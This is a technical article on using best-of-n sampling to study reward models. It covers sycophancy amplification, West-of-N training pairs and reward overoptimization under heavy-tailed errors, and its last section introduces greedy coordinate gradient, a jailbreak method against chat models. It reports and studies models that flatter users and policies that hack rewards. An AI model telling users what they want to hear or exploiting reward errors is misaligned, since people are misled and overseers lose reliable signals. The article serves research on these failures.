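Full-length responses can have all of these qualities, but there are far too many possible responses to score them all. A simple alternative is to sample a manageable number from a language model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the base distribution, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score, while worst-of-n keeps the one with the lowest. Both can use the same n responses, so finding the worst as well as the best requires no extra sampling or scoring.

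Developers also use best-of-n to produce answers and training data. Meta, for example, fine-tuned Llama 2 on responses it had selected this way. The highest-scoring responses are therefore sometimes shown to users or used for training, which is rarely true of extreme texts found by other searches.

The winners stay readable because an ordinary language model wrote every candidate and the reward model only chose among them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that a response $y$ wins, assuming no two responses have the same score:

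$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a single draw from the base distribution scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Their difference is the base probability of $y$. Best-of-n therefore can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the base model writes a certain string of gibberish once in $10^{40}$ responses, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in $10^{37}$, however high its score.

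Only the order of the scores matters here. Doubling every score, or stretching the top of the scale, doesn't change which responses are kept. This makes it easier to compare reward models, whose scales differ widely. Training with a KL penalty, however, depends on the scale. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies.

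The winners also depend on the base distribution. If the base model writes every answer as a bulleted list, the winners will be bulleted lists, even if the reward model would score plain paragraphs higher. If the base model's longer answers are more accurate, a reward model that scores only accuracy will pick long answers. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a feature, such as length, as a statistic of the scores, the features and the distribution of texts, so it can change with the texts even for the same reward model. They recommend testing any correction to a reward model with at least two base models.

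### How far the winners move

Take each response's quantile $U$, the share of base responses that score no higher than it does. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by about $nU^{n-1}$. For n = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, while a median response almost never wins. The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners. Since the average of $\log U$ among winners is $-1/n$, this comes to

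$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers used it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whereas the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000.

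The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. If the base model's most likely response has probability $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 16 and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005. Answers of a paragraph or more usually meet this condition, but one-word answers don't, since a chat model may give the same word half the time.

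The table gives the expected highest score for several values of n, assuming the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution. It also gives the bound on the divergence in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

| n | Expected highest score (standard deviations above the mean) | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Largest possible shift in the mean at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
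| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 |

The last column comes from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$. No policy with the same divergence has a higher average score. If the scores are normal with standard deviation $s$, the reweighting raises their mean by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves them normal with the same standard deviation. The divergence $D$ is then $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the mean rises by $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations.

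Best-of-n achieves 92% of the largest possible shift in mean score at n = 16 and 94% at n = 1,000. It is a good, low-compute stand-in for an ideally trained policy at the same distance from the base model, at least when the scores are roughly normal. Best-of-n and ideal training both reweight responses by score alone, so they favor similar texts.

It is also a slow way to reach high scores. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes about 60 times as much work and adds 1.5 standard deviations. Reaching seven standard deviations, as the best single token did in one of Christian and colleagues' ten reward models, would take on the order of a trillion samples. (The token scores weren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough comparison.)

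### When the two ends differ

When scores are normally distributed, worst-of-n is the mirror image of best-of-n. Real scores can be skewed, as the one-token scores were in nearly all of the ten reward models. The exponential distribution is a convenient example, with most responses scoring near the minimum and a few scoring far above the rest. Its skewness is 2, slightly higher than the highest skewness among those models.

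With exponential scores, the best of 16 responses is on average 2.38 standard deviations above the mean, while the worst is 0.94 below it. For n = 1,000, the figures are 6.49 and 1.00. But the bound on the divergence from the base distribution is the same for the best and the worst, because it depends only on ranks. Going from worst-of-16 to worst-of-1,000 moves the selected responses about four nats further from the base distribution but lowers their average score by only 0.06 standard deviations. Tiny differences in score then decide which response comes last, so reading it probably won't reveal much about what the reward model scores low.

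If the long tail is at the bottom, the worst responses are the informative ones instead. The skew can change from prompt to prompt, so it makes sense to plot the scores before reading the responses at either end. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) plots one reward model's scores for 128 responses to each of three randomly chosen prompts, and the three distributions are skewed to different degrees.

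### Measuring an attribute as n grows

A single winning response is only anecdotal evidence of what the reward model scores highly. A more reliable approach is to pick an attribute, such as length, hedging or agreement with the user, and measure how common it is among the winners as n increases.

This doesn't require new samples for each n. Suppose one has a pool of $N$ scored responses to a prompt, ranked from 1 (lowest) to $N$ (highest). If one drew n of them at random, the response with rank $i$ would win whenever the draw included it and the other n − 1 came from the $i-1$ responses below it. The probability of this is

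$$w_i(n) = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The best-of-n estimate is the average of the attribute over the pool with these weights, and counting ranks from the other end gives the worst-of-n estimate. With a pool of 64 and n = 16, the top response gets 25% of the weight, the second gets 19% and the tenth gets about 2%. At n = 64 the top response gets all of it, so the estimate depends on one text per prompt and is reliable only as an average over many prompts. It helps to have a pool several times larger than the largest n of interest.

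Some attributes are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. To measure agreement and hedging, a person or another language model must label each response.

The direction of the curve depends on a covariance. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in the average of any attribute $g$ under best-of-n is exactly

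$$n \,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

where the covariance is over responses from the base distribution. As n grows, $U^{n-1}$ shrinks toward zero for all but the highest-scoring responses. The attribute becomes more common if the top responses have more of it than the rest, whatever is true of the average response.

The curve can therefore change direction. Shapira and colleagues construct an example for policies trained with a KL penalty, and it carries over to best-of-n. Suppose that half of the responses agree with the user's mistake and all score 1. The other half correct it, and 95% of these score 0 while an excellent 5% score 5. Agreement scores higher on average (1 against 0.25), and the share of winners that agree rises from 50% with one sample to 85% with four. Larger samples are more likely to include an excellent correction, so agreement falls to 67% at n = 16 and 20%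 at n = 64. The reward model therefore appears to favor agreement in a test that stops at n = 4 and correction in a test at n = 64 alone, and each result is accurate for the range tested.

A rising curve doesn't show that the attribute itself raises the score, because the attribute may accompany something else that does. Having two reward models choose from the same pool can help narrow this down. Any correlations the base model introduced are then the same for both, so a difference between the curves comes from the reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares the lengths of the responses that several 7-billion-parameter reward models select under best-of-n. One that used ODIN, an existing method for separating length from quality, selected fewer very long responses but mostly replaced them with medium-length ones rather than short ones.

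Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, make an even closer comparison, between two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model that differ only in the final layer. They edit that layer to make the scores depend less on attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Then they run best-of-n with both versions on a fixed pool of candidates, with n at 16, 64 and 256, and a separate language model judges the selected responses. The edited version selects less verbose and less sycophantic responses of comparable quality. Since the two versions are otherwise identical, it is hard to attribute the change to anything but the edit.

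Tracking only one attribute is risky, though. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning on an open reward model's scores, with an added penalty for length. The responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Someone measuring only length would have judged the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness, whether the reward model is used for best-of-n or for training. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had reported enough to show that it removed a bias rather than shifting it to another attribute.

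### Sycophancy under best-of-n

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be the attribute that researchers have studied most closely in this way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the reward model from the training of Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. They first looked for the source of sycophancy in human judgments. They had a language model label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

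They then sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and let the reward model pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- giving more positive feedback on an argument when the user says they like it
- changing a factual answer to fit what the user believes
- repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

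The second and third became less common as n grew, but the first and third (repeating the user's mistake) became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Both experiments used the same reward model, but they had different starting models and prompts. Sharma and colleagues left the interaction between reward model and method for future work.

Best-of-n with the original reward model also looked less benign when compared with best-of-n using a modified version. The modified version put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. It consistently selected less sycophantic responses, so the pools contained answers that were more honest than the ones the original had selected.

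Another experiment separates the reward model's contribution from the base distribution's. They prompted the helpful-only model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each of 266 common misconceptions and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were sycophantic. An oracle that always picks a truthful response if there is one still picked a sycophantic response about 25% of the time, because none of the sampled responses was truthful according to Claude 2, which labeled them. Roughly 25 of the 75 percentage points are therefore due to the model that wrote the responses and 50 to the reward model that chose among them.

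More recent measurements may explain why the earlier results were mixed. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

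Then they ran best-of-n on a different language model, without special instructions. As n increased, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. An average over all the prompts could therefore fall even while sycophancy got worse on a third of them. It is better to plot the two groups separately, or even each prompt by itself where the pool is large enough.

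The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the curves. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might be responding to an encouraging style. They didn't control for length either. At least one of the prompts asks for the model's favorite color, which has no correct answer. But the best-of-n test used responses from another model, and the groups still moved in opposite directions, which would be surprising if the measured gap came only from the instructions.

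Both studies plot sycophancy only for the highest-scoring responses. The reward model had already scored the rejected responses too, and examining them might have shown whether it also penalizes bluntness.

### Using both extremes as training data

In *West-of-N* (a blend of "worst-of-N" and "best-of-N"), Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used both the best and the worst responses, but to improve a reward model rather than interpret one. They first trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, they ignored the human labels and sampled 64 responses from the language model they planned to train. They then used the preference model to find the best and worst responses through a tournament, since it compared responses two at a time and didn't assign scores. The best became the chosen response in a new training pair, and the worst became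 the rejected one. Finally, they trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human and synthetic pairs.

The paper compares several ways of making the synthetic pairs for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with held-out human choices. The win rate is how often a separately trained judge preferred the response the new reward model scored highest out of 64 to an ordinary response.

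| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate of best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best sample with a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best sample with the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Replacing a random response with the worst one added three points of accuracy. The gain may come from information about what makes a response bad, but a wider gap in quality also makes a pair's labels less likely to be reversed. When GPT-4 checked the pairs, it agreed with the labels more often as N increased.

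Across their datasets, the gains were similar to or larger than those from adding the same amount of human data, but smaller where the first preference model was less accurate. Pace and colleagues also prove that, for very large N, a pair is correctly labeled with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the preference model's largest error on any pair. This guarantee offers limited reassurance because the error may well be largest at the extremes.

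They raise this concern themselves, noting that selecting from a large enough N could start to exploit the preference model's mistakes, so that quality falls while the predicted preference keeps rising. They saw no sign of this up to N = 64, although the selected responses did become less likely under the language model as N grew. This is decent evidence that the highest- and lowest-scoring of a few dozen ordinary summaries still differ in quality in the way the preference model predicts.

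### What the base model almost never writes

The main weakness of best-of-n is that it can't select a response that isn't in the pool. If an attribute appears in a fraction $p$ of the base model's responses, the chance that a pool of $n$ contains it is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$. An attribute that appears once in 100,000 responses will therefore show up in best-of-1,000 at most 1% of the time, even if the reward model scores it higher than anything else.

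Training can have a much larger effect on the same attribute. Suppose these rare responses score 1.5 points above all the others, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal policy multiplies their probability relative to the others by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, and produces them 97% of the time. In practice, training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, and it might never produce these. But training usually draws far more than a thousand responses in total, and each time it reinforces one of these, the next becomes more likely. So training may greatly amplify an attribute even if its curve is flat under best-of-n.

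Attributes that appear in nearly every response are equally hard to study, because the pool has almost nothing to compare them with. Shapira and colleagues show that, under a KL penalty, the change in a yes-or-no attribute is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero at either extreme. (In the rare case above, the difference in exponentiated scores was large enough to outweigh this.)

Changing the base distribution partly solves this problem, as was done when a model was instructed to agree with users in half of its responses. This guarantees enough examples of both kinds, but introduces the differences in style already mentioned. It also works only for attributes that somebody already suspects.

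## When a very high score stops meaning a good text

Drawing more samples is the simplest way to reach rarer responses, but the top-scoring response may then get worse. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Overoptimization means raising the score past the point where real quality stops improving or starts to fall.

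### Quality plus error

Write the score of a response as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the real quality of the response, on the same scale as the score, and $X$ is the reward model's error. (From here on $U$ is the score itself, not its quantile.) All three are relative to the average for the prompt, so arbitrary offsets drop out. The equation assumes nothing, because $X$ is simply whatever is left over. The assumptions that matter are about how often large errors occur and whether they are related to quality.

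Suppose first that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that both are normal with standard deviation 1. Quality and error then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any excess score is quality. The best of 1,000 responses has an expected score of 4.58 and an expected quality of 2.29. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version for independent normal variables:

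$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the errors had nine times the variance of quality, only a tenth of the excess score would come from quality. Even so, a higher score would always mean a better text on average.

Now suppose the reward model scores 999 texts in 1,000 perfectly, and the remaining one contains a flaw, perhaps an odd phrase, that adds 20 points to its score. Quality is still normal with standard deviation 1, and flawed texts are no better or worse than others.

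| n | Chance that the winner is flawed | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 2.5 |

Small pools rarely contain a flawed text. When a pool does contain one, that text gets the highest score even if it is mediocre. As the pool grows from 100 to 1,000 samples, the expected top score therefore jumps from about 4 to 14 while the quality of the top-scoring text falls. A pool of 100,000 samples contains about a hundred flawed texts, and the best of those has the highest score. Quality doesn't return to its earlier peak until the pool exceeds 50,000 samples.

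The second reward model would do much better than the first on an ordinary accuracy test. It picks the better response in 99.9% of random pairs, compared with 75% for the first, and would probably make no errors on a test set of a few hundred pairs. Its mean squared error is also lower, 0.4 compared with 1.

For someone trying to find out what the reward model rewards, though, the flawed winner is more useful than a good text, because it exposes the error. The lowest-scoring texts wouldn't reveal it. The flaw only adds points, so the lowest-scoring of 1,000 responses is still the worst, with an expected quality of −3.24. A flaw that subtracted 20 points would instead make the lowest scores misleading and leave the highest ones accurate.

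### Heavy and light tails

How much a very high score says about quality depends largely on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally,

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed. In the normal distribution, which is light-tailed, values more than six standard deviations above the mean are about 1.4 million times rarer than values more than three above. In a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, doubling an already large threshold makes values above it only about eight times rarer.

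*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average quality of texts that score above a threshold $t$ changes as $t$ grows without limit. It proves two contrasting results, and both require the error in the score to be independent of quality.

In the first, the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail. (They need a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, which says that when the sum of two errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge.) Average quality above the threshold then falls back to the average for all texts:

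$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

A sufficiently high score gives no information about a text's quality, because extreme scoring errors are much more likely than extreme quality. Nearly every extreme score therefore comes from such an error, and the texts with these errors are otherwise ordinary.

In the second case, the chance of an error above $t+1$ becomes negligible relative to the chance of one above $t$ as $t$ grows. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors don't, even though they are light-tailed. If the condition holds and quality has no upper limit, average quality above the threshold also grows without limit as the threshold rises.

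Results about what happens as the score threshold rises indefinitely can be misleading at the scores a real search reaches. In the rare-flaw example, the error is never more than 20 and is independent of quality, so a high enough threshold selects excellent texts. But nearly all texts that score above 5 are flawed, and their average quality is about zero. Average quality recovers only as the threshold approaches 20.

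### Why a KL penalty may not help

Heavy tails can also undermine the KL penalty used in policy training. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base distribution's scores are heavy-tailed, policies can have arbitrarily high average scores with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This result doesn't require independence.

A policy can raise its average score substantially by producing a very high-scoring text on rare occasions. Suppose the base model writes a text with a score of one million once in a trillion responses, and a new policy writes it once in 100,000. The average score rises by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Quality hardly changes, because the other 99,999 responses are the same as before. This is impossible with light-tailed scores, because the average score must approach the base model's average as the divergence goes to zero.

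Training won't necessarily find such policies. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that with a fixed penalty the score and the divergence will more likely grow together. But they did produce the failure deliberately, by training a 1-billion-parameter language model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as true quality and added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The penalty adjusted automatically to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than normal. Later, "the" dominated the responses, and the score passed a billion.

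They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In most cases, the standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error. With normal errors, the quality of the selected sample kept rising as n grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose until somewhere between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably. So an error that accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores can undermine even a search small enough to run on many laptops.

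### What the scores of real reward models look like

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores were close to normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with a slight skew toward high scores and an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. But random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's output, so they also had Starling score 16,000 responses from a chat version of Llama 2. Those scores looked roughly normal, with the longer tail at the low end.

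To find high-scoring texts too rare to turn up in such a sample, they searched for them directly with a fast version of greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to propose token swaps. The best text this search found for Starling scored only 2.24. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would write it about once in $10^{582}$ responses.

Suppose a policy returned this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. Kwa and colleagues calculate a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and a gain in average score of 0.0257. That gain is correct if Llama's average score was −0.33, but their printed formula has +0.33, which would make the gain 0.019. Either gain is very small for so much divergence. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-n at the same divergence, with about 1.7 million samples, would raise the score by five standard deviations.

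These results suggest light tails but don't establish them. One search method run for 1,000 steps is weak evidence about the highest score that exists, and later searches on other reward models reached far higher scores. Kwa and colleagues note that they covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences and can't rule out a heavy tail. They also measured the score rather than the error, though they expect light-tailed scores to mean light-tailed errors, since otherwise equally large differences in quality would have to offset the large errors.

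The more doubtful assumption is that error is independent of quality, which they say real reward models seem to violate. Dependence can matter even when error and quality are uncorrelated. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal, and the error is zero except for texts of middling quality (between −1 and 1), where it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The reward model is therefore right on average at every level of quality. But because only middling texts have errors, they make up nearly all of the texts with very high scores, and average quality levels off as the score threshold rises. Their footnote gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better middling texts need a smaller error to pass the threshold. The counterexample still works, since average quality stays bounded even though the errors are light-tailed.

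### Measuring the decline

Measuring overoptimization directly requires ratings of the real quality of a huge number of responses, and collecting them from people is too slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized the smaller models' scores by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

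It rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two simple curves described the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gold score is $a^2/4b$. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats, or some 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, and the curve still fit. This makes it more convincing than a curve chosen after seeing all the data.

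If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising, so its decline shows that at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that errors and quality are related, although they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors. As the rare-flaw example shows, it's also possible that the decline would eventually reverse in a search far larger than anyone has run.

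Larger reward models did better, mainly because the constant responsible for the decline shrank steadily as they grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score, but training on the same data four times didn't.

Changing the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

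Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and the gold score also started to fall at a much higher divergence. So a divergence of 10 nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimization for the two methods. They looked more alike when compared at the same reward model score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores.

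These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts look quite different. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a 12-million-parameter reward model scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Gist of the winning answer | Reward model score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
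| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, "sponge", wins at n = 10 but loses to "tornado" at n = 100. Someone who read only the n = 100 winner would conclude that the reward model's scores no longer reflected the question, yet the winner at n = 30,000 has the highest gold score of all. The gold model is fallible too, since it scores "pothole" above "sponge". This setup can't measure how well the gold model agrees with people.

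### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can improve average quality by more than

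$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit is the $\sqrt{2D}$ ceiling on what any policy can gain at a given KL divergence, applied here to quality instead of score. The second comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and nothing is known about the rest. The most one can hope for is the best of the roughly $2pM$ compared responses that suit the prompt. Past that point, a larger KL divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

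The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. But the divergence of best-of-n also grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so ten times as many comparisons support about ten times as many samples.

Their experiment follows the gold-model design with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. For each trained model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Linear fits in $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ were much worse, but a linear fit in $\log M$ was nearly as good, and for the smallest reward model it can't be distinguished from the square-root fit.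 So there is good evidence that returns are slow and logarithmic, but less that they follow the square root. They haven't tested the law on human preferences or on trained policies.

### When to stop sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that shows why the right number of samples is hard to choose. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the base model, $R$ the largest possible quality, and $C$ a measure of how rarely the base model writes the responses of an ideal policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the winner of best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at most

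$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as n grows because the pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because the responses with the largest errors can become up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error among winners can be up to $n\varepsilon^2$. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall grows this way. These are worst cases, and the shortfall can be far smaller when the reward model's errors are spread evenly.

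They also tested best-of-8,192 with four reward models on questions with known answers, so the results don't depend on a gold model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, the small language model used as the base.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school math) | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH (harder math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
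| Gemma-based, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K, 6 for MMLU and 4 for MATH, so only the loss on GSM8K is clear. Accuracy on GSM8K first improved with n, then fell below the base model's while the score kept rising. The reward model used comes from OpenAssistant and is apparently the one whose scores on random tokens looked normal to Kwa and colleagues. If so, normal-looking scores are little protection against overoptimization.

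With the other three reward models, accuracy was still higher after thousands of samples than at the start. A high-scoring text from a large pool may therefore be good, and it is worth checking a reward model on questions with known answers before drawing strong conclusions from its highest-scoring texts.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that gives high-scoring responses weight in proportion to their scores instead of always taking the top one. It guarantees a minimum performance no matter how many samples one draws. It turned the 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain, which is about the margin of error, but made little difference where best-of-n already worked well.

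*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Its method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both reward model scores and true quality ratings to find the n at which quality stops rising. HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the responses at random but favors those with higher scores.

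One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with scores that were wrong only for the top 5%, where higher-scoring responses were worse. From about 50 samples on, the tuned soft version of best-of-n achieved roughly 10% higher quality than the ordinary version. In another test, small reward models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger one. Some of these showed the usual rise and fall in quality. Others conflicted with real quality from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

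HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, expected quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too general as stated. In the rare-flaw example, quality rises until n is about 150, falls until about 3,000 and then rises again, and making quality bounded by capping it at 5 in either direction would hardly change those numbers. The theorem holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Checking this requires quality ratings for responses with the very highest scores. A calibration set of a few hundred responses would probably not contain any flawed ones, so its scores would give no reason to stop increasing n.

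## Following gradients to extreme token sequences

Best-of-n can only find responses that the base model occasionally generates. Another kind of search edits a response directly, using the reward model's gradient to decide which edits to try. This search can reach texts too rare to find with any realistic number of samples, but most of them aren't ordinary prose.

### Why a text can't change gradually

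A token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. But the network first looks up a long vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the rest of the computation uses only these vectors, which can change gradually. One can follow the gradient through the space of embeddings to a very high score, then replace each vector with the embedding of the nearest real token. However, the optimized vectors may not be close to any token, and the replacement can lose much of the gain. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes this as a weakness of earlier attempts to apply feature visualization to language models.

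Another approach keeps a probability for every token at each position and adjusts the probabilities gradually. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) tests two ways of passing these probabilities to a reward model. The first averages the token embeddings, weighted by probability, so a position might be 60% "love" and 40% "hope". Reward models aren't trained on such blends, and a high score for a blend doesn't guarantee a high score for either word. The second, the straight-through estimator, gives the reward model only the most likely token at each position but computes the gradient as if the model had received the probabilities.

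Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) works with real tokens throughout, rather than blends, and uses the gradient only to estimate which token swaps are worth trying.

### One iteration of greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues published GCG in 2023 as a way to find strings that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. To use it on a reward model, one starts with any response of the desired length and swaps one token at a time to try to raise its score.

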